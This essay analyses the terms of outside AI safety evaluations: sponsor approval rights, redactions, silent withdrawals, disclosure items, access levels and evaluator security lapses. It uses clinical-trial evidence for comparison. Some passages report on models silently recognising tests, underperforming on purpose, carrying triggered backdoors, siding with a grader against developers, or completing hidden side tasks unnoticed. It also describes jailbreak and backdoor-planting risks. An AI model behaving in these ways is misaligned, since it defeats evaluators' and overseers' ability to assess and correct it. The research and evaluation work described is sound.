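OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their own summaries of evaluators' findings. Such summaries often appear in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI showed its summary to the evaluator before publication to confirm the facts, but kept the final say over the system card. An evaluator in this position needs the right to publish separately, because it cannot control how the company presents the evaluation.

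A more recent arrangement gives the evaluator more control over the summary. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with ten business days of access and no payment. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. By writing first and signing off last, an evaluator can decide what the summary is about and reject misleading edits.

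Still, a right to edit is stronger than a right to comment, and readers of the final version cannot tell which sentences changed. The value of METR's signature also depends on whether an evaluator that refuses to sign may publish its own text. If it may, the developer has a reason to compromise. Otherwise, refusing only removes the evaluator's findings from the system card, which could suit a developer that disliked them. Anyone who copies this arrangement should settle this in writing.

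An evaluator can make edits visible by publishing the earlier version as well. METR (2026) did this with its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had seen non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It released both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them. METR was reviewing a written argument, which is less sensitive than an unreleased model, but the case shows that a developer can share private information with an evaluator and accept public disagreement.

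### Evidence from clinical trials

There appears to be no study of how often approval rights change or stop AI safety reports. The best measured evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies have long paid academic doctors to test their products. An ethics committee approves the written plan for a trial, called the protocol, before the trial starts. Protocols often include the terms for publication, so researchers can compare the rights a company reserved with those disclosed in the published article.

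Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 trials that companies had initiated in Denmark in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, for a total of 40. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. The team also examined 44 protocols from 2004. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a post on a medical blog, reports that the share with company ownership or approval had risen to 61%, and that a further 32% had other constraints.

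A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could block a manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 protocols placed no constraints on the researchers.

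The phrase "block or at least review" covers two rights that differ in an important way. The researchers first tried to separate them, with one category for a right to disapprove and another for a right to review and comment, but merged the categories because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous. These were trained investigators who had the text in front of them and no deadline from a sponsor, so an evaluator's staff should not assume that they can tell a comment clause from a veto by its general tone.

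Kasenda and colleagues then checked whether published articles disclosed these agreements. They found articles for 240 of the trials in which the company had a right to block or review publication. In 177 of them (74%), the article did not mention the agreement. In another 18, the authors' statement suggested that there were no constraints. Company employees also co-authored two-thirds of all the articles the team found, so a company could influence many texts without using a formal right.

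These studies do not show that the clauses suppressed results. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the doctors whether companies had used their rights, and say they cannot estimate the effect on publication. Their figures allow a rough comparison. Articles appeared for 61% of the trials with a right to block or review and 72% of those without constraints. The difference is in the expected direction, but only 39 trials had no constraints, so chance could easily explain it. Most of the unconstrained trials also had doctors rather than companies as their formal sponsors, and may have differed in other ways.

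Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied more recent Danish trials, from 2012 and 2013, and their findings suggest that little had changed. Explicit constraints limited the trial researchers' right to publish in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten they partly sponsored. Companies could delay publication in half of all 42 trials. The team had to sign confidentiality agreements to obtain the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses.

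Universities describe their own standards as much stricter. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the officials who negotiate trial agreements at American medical schools, and 107 of 122 schools took part (*Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, Psychiatric News). Of the respondents, 93% said a sponsor must not be able to block publication, and 89% would not let it revise the manuscript (Croasdale 2005, *Drug trial agreements called into question*). However, 96% would accept a time-limited review.

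The same officials were less strict about clauses that could have a similar effect. Half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 80% would let it own the data. *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) also reports that 62% would keep the agreement's terms confidential and 21% would forbid researchers to discuss the results after the trial without the sponsor's consent. If 93% rejected a veto over publication and 21% accepted one over discussion, at least 14% must have done both, so a policy against publication vetoes is not enough.

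Written permission to publish can matter a great deal in a dispute. In 2000, the company Immune Response took legal action against the University of California at San Francisco, seeking $7 million, after researchers published negative results for its experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analysis, and the company had withheld some of the data. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. An evaluator that had agreed to the terms in the first OpenAI excerpt could make that argument only if it had written approval.

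The percentages from medicine do not apply to AI. Many drug trials run at dozens of hospitals, so it is reasonable to stop one hospital from publishing its small share of the data before the main results appear. Kasenda and colleagues accept such restrictions if they are temporary. An AI evaluator usually has the complete results of its own test. It can also repeat part of its work once the model is public, whereas a trial with hundreds of patients is expensive to repeat.

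In other ways, AI evaluators are in a weaker position. Drug companies submit trial reports to regulators, so regulators still see the results if a company blocks an article. Medical journals can also refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises authors to avoid such agreements. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites or in the developer's system card, where no editor asks about the contract. They also depend on developers for most of their early access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer.

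As in the trials, readers rarely learn about a sponsor's rights unless a rule requires disclosure. METR's notes on independence are far better than the usual practice in the trials, but they are one organisation's choice. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, SecureBio said that it had kept control of its methods, but did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed or approved the text.

### How long readers wait

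Even a sponsor that approves every report can delay publication. The invented agreement in the previous section gives the developer 30 days to review a draft and lets it extend the review once by another 30 days. In this example, the developer releases the model a week after the evaluator's access ends, and the evaluator needs nine days after testing ends to write its report.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
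| 21 | The evaluator's access ends |
| 28 | The developer releases the model |
| 30 | The evaluator sends its draft |
| 60 | The first review period ends, and the developer extends it |
| 90 | The extension ends |

Readers wait 90 − 28 = 62 days after the release, two for the evaluator's writing and 60 for the developer's review. Without the extension, they would wait 32 days. To publish on release day after a full 30-day review, the evaluator would have had to send its draft two days before the agreement's timeline began, before it had tested anything.

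During those 62 days, people are already using the model, and the developer's system card may be the only public account of the test. The developer also chooses the release date, so it can lengthen the wait without breaching the contract.

Reviews can be much faster than this. METR first received access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, and dated the published version November 19. A five-day review in the invented case would end on day 35, a week after the release. But the speed had a drawback for METR too. On November 12, two days before METR sent the preliminary report, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally run its evaluations again.

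A better clause would tie the review period to the release. The developer could have 30 days while the model is unreleased but only seven once the public can use it, with no extension. In the example, the review would end on day 37, and readers would wait nine days. The clause should also state that the period starts when the evaluator sends the draft, that a corrected draft does not restart it, and that the evaluator may publish if the developer does not reply. If the developer publicly describes the results before the review ends, the evaluator should be free to publish its own summary the same day.

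## Redactions, silent exits and disclosure of terms

A deadline stops a sponsor from delaying a report forever, but the sponsor may still have a fair claim to keep some facts in it secret. The evaluator then needs an agreement that gives the sponsor control over only those facts. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed how four companies use AI internally, and published an account of where the arrangement fell short.

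### How METR separated the facts from the report

The work went in this order.

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. It could remove a fact or have METR anonymise it.
4. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.
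5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft, as a notice and not as a request for approval.
6. METR published the report with a short statement about redactions.

Until a company approved its first non-public fact, in step 3, it could also leave without the public learning that it had taken part.

The order of these steps protected METR because the companies had settled which facts it could use before they saw the public draft. OpenAI had a much stronger position in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation because it approved the finished post and could see which conclusion each confidential fact supported.

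Step 3 still left the companies some influence. A company that has read a private report about itself can probably guess the public report's conclusions, and it can withhold facts that would support an unwelcome one. METR could presumably still state that conclusion, but with less evidence.

The redaction statement was meant to warn readers of this. In it, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the report. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported key claims, and these removals are unmarked. Readers therefore know that METR stands by its conclusions, but not how much is missing. A count of the removed passages would have given them a better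 idea without revealing any secrets.

METR needed good relations with the companies, so it was slower to contest redactions and more willing to leave out weak but unflattering claims. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing unless the evaluator would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company, which readers cannot check. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, since a regulator with limited staff would like to know which company to visit first. However, companies might refuse to join an exercise that ranked them.

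### Silent exit

A silent exit lets a sponsor withdraw from an evaluation without the public being told. In METR's pilot, companies could do this until after METR had written the private reports, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself and withdrawn because it disliked them. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers cannot tell how many started it.

METR had reason to offer this, because the process had no established template and a company's lawyers may not agree to an experiment if leaving it would draw press coverage. Companies can also withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff time.

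The design of the pilot made a withdrawal particularly hard to notice. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it did not tie the report to any product release. When an evaluator usually tests a company's new models, people may ask why one was released without a report. In a first pilot, however, outsiders did not know which companies to expect. If METR repeated the exercise, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026, they would be able to notice when a company from the first round was missing from the second.

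Under the four-tier scheme, a silent-exit clause belongs in Tier 3 when several companies share one report, because the evaluator can still tell readers that the companies had the right to exit silently, as METR did. If there is only one sponsor, its exit may prevent the report that would have disclosed this right. The clause then belongs in Tier 4, unless the evaluator is allowed to disclose it elsewhere.

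A better clause would let a sponsor leave silently only until it receives its first results. A withdrawal after that point could be a reaction to the findings, so the evaluator should be free to report it. If sponsors refuse to be named, the evaluator can ask to publish only the numbers, such as "six companies began and four finished".

### What readers can infer from silence

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether readers know that a test took place. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of new models have a serious problem, and that an outside test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

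First, suppose readers know that an evaluator tested a model and that the sponsor withheld an adverse result. Suppose also that 200 out of 1,000 tested models have a serious problem, and the test flags 160 of them. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 sound models, so 160 of the 240 adverse results are correct. Even without seeing the report, readers can infer that the chance this model has a serious problem is 160 ÷ 240, or 67%, up from 20% before they knew the result.

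Now suppose that evaluators secretly test only half of the models, and that sponsors suppress half of the adverse results and publish all the others. Of the 500 tested models, 100 have a serious problem. The test flags 80 of these, and sponsors suppress 40 of those results. The test also flags 40 of the 400 sound models, and sponsors suppress 20 of those. A model with no published report could be in either of the first two rows of this table.

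| | Serious problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Tested, adverse result suppressed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| All models without a report | 140 | 420 | 560 |

The chance of a serious problem is now 140 ÷ 560, or 25%. Silence has raised the readers' estimate by only 5 percentage points, from 20%, whereas knowing about the withheld result raised it by 47. The increase is about nine-tenths smaller when the test itself is secret, because readers can't tell the 60 models with suppressed results from the 500 that nobody tested. Even if sponsors suppressed every adverse result, the figure would rise only to 29%.

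The published reports would mislead readers too. The sponsors in this example publish 380 favorable results and 60 adverse ones, so about 14% of the published tests find a problem, compared with 24% of all tests.

A sponsor also gains more by suppressing a bad result when nobody knows about the test, because suppression then does it almost no harm. When everyone knows about the test, suppressing the result mostly replaces bad news with strong suspicion.

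In practice, a missing report is weaker evidence of a serious problem than the 67% figure would imply, because sponsors sometimes withdraw for reasons unrelated to the findings. Suppose that every test is public, that one in ten ends early for an innocent reason, and that sponsors suppress half of the adverse results from the rest. When a known test produces no report, the chance of a serious problem is then 44%, still much higher than the 25% under secrecy.

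Evaluators have legitimate reasons to keep a test secret for a while. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places the name of the developer behind an unreleased model in its most restricted category, for information that only the researchers directly involved may know. Disclosing the name could reveal that a new product is coming. That reason no longer applies once the model is released, so an agreement should let the evaluator confirm from then on that it tested the model, whether or not the report is published.

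### Four criteria for judging redactions

A marked redaction shows readers that something is missing, but they have to rely on someone who has seen the full text to know whether it matters. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess the redactions in its report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR judged them on four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

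- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

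METR applied the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages. It said that four of the redactions protected intellectual property, and METR found this broadly accurate, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction a matter of public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

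These corrections are small, but they show why someone should check each redaction. Readers may be more willing to accept a redaction labelled "public safety", which sounds like it benefits everyone, than one labelled "operational security", which mainly protects the company.

The earlier review changed the final report. METR considered two sets of redacted details important to its view of the models. One concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and the other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report kept the details secret but described the kind of information Anthropic had shared, so readers could see what METR's judgment relied on.

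That case also suggests broadening the fourth criterion, which METR limits to redactions that matter to its disagreements with a report. But METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1. Reassurance that readers cannot check deserves at least as much attention as criticism, so an evaluator should ask whether a redaction matters to any of its conclusions.

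A larger limitation is that the criteria apply to passages that a company wrote and then removed, not to facts that it never included. In the March review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in private correspondence, some of which was significant. Anthropic told METR that one of its automated checks had failed to run on 4% of the tasks used to train the model, though a basic human review of those tasks found nothing more worrying. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. Readers learned this because METR included it in its review.

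A report can contain no redactions and still rest largely on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found this in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had marked no redactions for METR to comment on, but its argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that it had only summarised. A count of redactions is therefore useful only alongside a list of the non-public evidence behind each conclusion.

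### When the sponsor removes most of the evidence

The redactions in those two sabotage reports were minor. METR's study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, was a much harder case. According to METR's account of the terms, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic had a broad right to redact, but METR had the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and tell readers whether the findings depended appreciably on redacted material.

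METR used these rights fully. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret they protected. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress and its detailed description of the data it had seen, which METR replaced with a summary.

METR chose its own conclusions, but Anthropic could use redactions to limit how precise and persuasive they were. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be. Researchers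 at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, which is a good reason to let other experts examine it.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a tradeoff and said that the company was still weighing it. The safety argument for the redactions is serious. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the same argument would apply to almost any informative finding about the speed of AI research, and it always favors the company's commercial interests. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to see the evidence and judge the argument.

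A contract can require the evaluator to publish a redacted version of its report and give the full one to a named public body. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, suggests that evaluators prepare different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. It proposes this mainly for dangerous test material, but the idea would also suit commercially sensitive evidence. The blogger thezvi favors a more forceful route, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

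Another useful clause would end a redaction once the sponsor publishes the same information. McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to release its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks. Without such a clause, a company could remove evidence from an outside evaluator's report and later publish the favorable parts itself, while the evaluator still could not disclose the rest.

On October 15, while METR was still working on that study, Anthropic described narrower terms for a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction if it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld. CNA's *Anthropic grants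 AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the material that Anthropic may redact.

The following table compares METR's rights under four arrangements, all from 2026.

| Arrangement | Could the sponsor block a conclusion? | Which facts could it remove? | What could METR tell readers? |
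|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI | Yes, if the conclusion relied on non-public information | Confidential information | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | No, but a company could leave silently before approving any facts | Any non-public information about itself | That the companies had these rights, and which redactions METR thought highly relevant |
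| Research speed study, Anthropic | No, for overall conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Employee-level access, Anthropic | No | Narrowly defined categories | That it disagreed with a particular redaction |

The right to dispute a redaction in public is the most valuable addition. It gives the company a reason to redact less and shows readers which redactions the evaluator disputes. The arrangement is new, and its value will depend on what happens when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic considers secret. Anthropic's public announcement of METR's access also helps, because a long silence from METR would now attract attention.

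Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but the evaluator then has to criticise a company that is about to decide whether to give it more access and freedom to publish.

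### What a report should disclose

Official guidance barely addresses sponsors' powers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance comes closest. It asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any potential conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer. An evaluator could follow this advice by writing "the developer gave us access" without mentioning that the developer could have blocked the report.

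The Canadian institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026, the network issued *Best Practice*, which covers how third-party evaluators should choose tests that can be run and scored automatically, run them and fix faults. The network asks evaluators to report why they are doing an evaluation, but none of the main parts of the guidance deals with a sponsor's terms. The guidance also excludes deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people to do harm. Sponsors have particular reason to restrict publication of such work. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, participants in a discussion of evaluation practice treated the question of what to share as still open.

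Evaluators therefore need their own standard. The six items below combine the Canadian advice with METR's practice and the problems described above.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who supplied the model, information, money or permission |
| Money | Any payment or free use of models, and whether it could depend on the results |
| Access | Which version the evaluator tested, for how long, and what it requested but did not get |
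| Control | Who could block, edit or remove what, and whether each limit on that power is written or informal |
| Redactions | How many there are, where they are, the reason for each, and which conclusions depend on the missing material |
| Withdrawals | How many sponsors left after work began, and whether they had seen results |

METR already discloses much of this. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, discloses that developers give it free access to their models, and has a policy of reporting any conflict of interest it cannot remove. The main gap, at least in the *Frontier Risk Report*, is the disclosure of withdrawals.

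A useful statement can be short. Take the invented agreement from the section on sorting conditions, after the evaluator has turned the developer's veto into a right to comment and removed the secrecy clause. With both sponsors' names added, the report could begin like this:

> The developer supplied the model for 21 days, and a government agency paid 40% of the cost. No sponsor withdrew, and the fee did not depend on the findings. The developer did not allow fine-tuning, so the results may understate what an attacker could achieve. The developer had 30 days to comment on the draft but could not block it. The agency could remove security-sensitive details and removed two passages about how the model broke into one network. The evaluator agrees with one removal and disputes the other. Neither removal affects the finding that the model broke into four of the ten networks.

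The evaluator should draft this statement before signing, leave blanks for the redactions and withdrawals, and attach it to the agreement. If a sponsor objects to a sentence, the parties can argue about it before anyone knows the test results.

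## Conditions on access and confidentiality

The sample statement at the end of the last section includes a warning that the results may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the developer did not allow fine-tuning. Most limits on access call for a similar warning. They rarely stop an evaluator from publishing, but they restrict what its tests can establish. Many also protect something valuable, so an evaluator has to work out which ones it can accept.

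### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it and time to test it. It divides access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to those calculations.

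The following table breaks these depths into the items that an evaluator might request.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with filters on | How the product responds to users and simple attacks | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters |
| Filters off | Whether the model itself refuses, and how much the filters add | Abilities that the model's training to refuse conceals |
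| Helpful-only model | Roughly how much the model can do when it cooperates | Abilities that need extra training to bring out |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether a low score reflects refusal, deliberate underperformance or inability | Anything the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning and answer probabilities | What an attacker could bring out with extra training | Behavior that shows only in the internals |
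| Full internals | Hidden behavior, such as silently recognising a test | How training produced that behavior |
| Training information | Whether a skill is general or memorised | How the model performs in use |

The main danger of shallow access is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability the model has. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an evaluator with access only to the launch version could have reported that it refused, but not what the railfree version could do.

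Rare behavior is another source of false negatives. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. A developer's cap on requests can easily rule out 300 attempts at each of thousands of questions. But if the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can read off the 1% from one request.

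Extra attempts do not help if the evaluator never thinks of the right prompt. A *backdoor*, for example, is behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues argue that black-box testing is very unlikely to find one, even if the evaluator also has the whole training dataset. Giving evaluators more information therefore cannot always make up for limiting them to black-box access.

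Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behavior by AI models, points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning text. It argues that detecting this requires white-box access, which would let evaluators alter the model's internal state during a test and see whether its behavior changes. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

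Information about training can change what a result means. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that the training data may have contained many TikZ drawings of animals. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a model plan a laboratory procedure needs to know whether the training data contained similar plans.

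Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training process. According to a digest by MINT Research, Apollo proposed three levels of access in July 2026: saved versions of the model from during training, then the training data and the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and finally the developer's decisions when it saw warning signs. Apollo fears that covert misbehavior may peak during training and be hard to see by the end. For one experiment, it fine-tuned and tested saved versions from an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This suggests that behavior can change a lot within a run, but here it got worse towards the end, so a test of the final version might have caught it.

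The time allowed also limits what evaluators can do with their access. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

They combine the three aspects into three access levels, which they match to standards in the European Union's code of practice. AL1 is black-box access, including the helpful-only model and the raw reasoning, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds fine-tuning and answer probabilities, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 adds full internals and detailed training information, for when the release decision depends on the results. All three levels require at least 20 business days.

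### What companies provided in 2025

The Future of Life Institute table used in the section on publication also has entries on access, which describe it as it stood in 2025.

| Developer and model | Deepest access listed | Longest access for any evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release versions through an interface | Not listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than two weeks, up to three |
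| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version with filters off | More than three weeks, up to five |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not listed |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

A base model has not yet had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. No entry lists fine-tuning or access to internals, so all the access in the table is black-box. The last column gives the most any one evaluator had, and others may have had much less. Google DeepMind's evaluators could switch off the filters, but the table does not list a helpful-only model for them, so the model's own refusals may have hidden some of its abilities.

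Access has since improved for at least one evaluator. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies shared internal models with METR, along with the models' raw reasoning. One of the four was Meta, for which the table had listed nothing a few months earlier.

### RUSI's matrix of security risks

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could work out parts of a model's design from its answer probabilities, or use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The most detailed attempt to sort such risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. RUSI says the paper does not necessarily reflect the views of Google, which supported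 the project, but Google is also one of the companies that decide how much access evaluators get.

Their Access-Risk Matrix compares types of access with types of risk. The summary counts six types of access, although the matrix has eight rows because it separates, for example, reading a model's internals from changing them. The seven risks are:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough to build a similar model
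- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks, which get around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that outlasts the agreement

A further column covers weaponisation, the real-world harm that could result.

Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high if the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. They rate it as medium if the access helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They base the ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative.

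For example, sending prompts and reading outputs carries a high risk of jailbreaks, because an attacker can exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training, try inputs that the safety training did not cover, and learn from which requests the model refuses. Changing a model's internals carries a high risk of manipulation, because someone could poison the model, plant a backdoor or remove its safety controls. Evaluation data carries a high risk of accidental exposure, because a leak could reveal sensitive findings and methods.

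The ratings describe what an attacker could do with each kind of access. Giving that access to a particular evaluator may add far less risk. For example, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a model after its release. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer then deletes, no customer ever uses the altered model.

Hurel and colleagues also suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk except manipulation. They propose countering jailbreaks with an isolated environment for fine-tuning, a time-limited testing window and an agreement on how to disclose flaws. For accidental exposure, they propose secure computing environments, staff training and a duty to report incidents. For access that might outlast the agreement, they suggest credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending access and a fixed end date in the contract. Omitting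 manipulation is odd, because they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The isolated environment they propose for fine-tuning would deal with much of that risk.

Some of the controls could damage an evaluation. The paper recommends preventing theft by logging and reviewing sessions and requiring the destruction of data. But a developer that reviews sessions may see the evaluator's test questions, and an evaluator that destroys its transcripts cannot defend its findings later. The matrix also has no column for dangers that an evaluator misses because it lacked access, so a developer that used the matrix alone would see the risks of granting access but not the risks of refusing it.

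Contracts should list the specific items of access, because papers define the access levels differently. Hurel and colleagues borrow AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move raw reasoning text from AL1 to AL2. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" might therefore not get that text, which is the most useful evidence.

### How METR protects what it receives

A developer will share more with an evaluator that can keep secrets. METR uses six confidentiality levels and animal codenames, and it restricts each non-public model to the researchers evaluating it. Only they can prompt the model or see its outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room display, a bet on a prediction market, or a statement that METR does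 not have access to something.

METR does not discuss the drawbacks of this secrecy, but it must make mistakes harder to catch. A colleague who would have noticed a badly scored task cannot see the transcript, and the people who maintain the main code cannot see an error in the secret copy. An agreement can reduce this problem by giving the same access as the testing team to one or two reviewers who did not run the tests. This adds very little security risk for the sponsor.

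Confidentiality also limits what informed people can say in public debate. METR asks staff to base comments about developers only on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims such as that no company is close to a certain capability. The rule is sensible because the confidence with which a well-informed person speaks can reveal confidential information. However, it also means that people with the most access can say less in public than outsiders who are guessing.

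METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the March incident, according to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a software flaw silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker spent about $600,000 worth of credits for public models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it and had no way to set a spending limit. METR was also used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, so neither stood out.

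In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made a database of unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly tried the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or took any non-public data.

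The staff limits worked in March because the researcher had no sensitive access for the attacker to steal. They could not have helped in May, because METR had put sensitive data in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where it can. A sponsor can reasonably ask for measures like these, since they don't reduce what an evaluator can discover.

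### Protecting the evaluator from the developer

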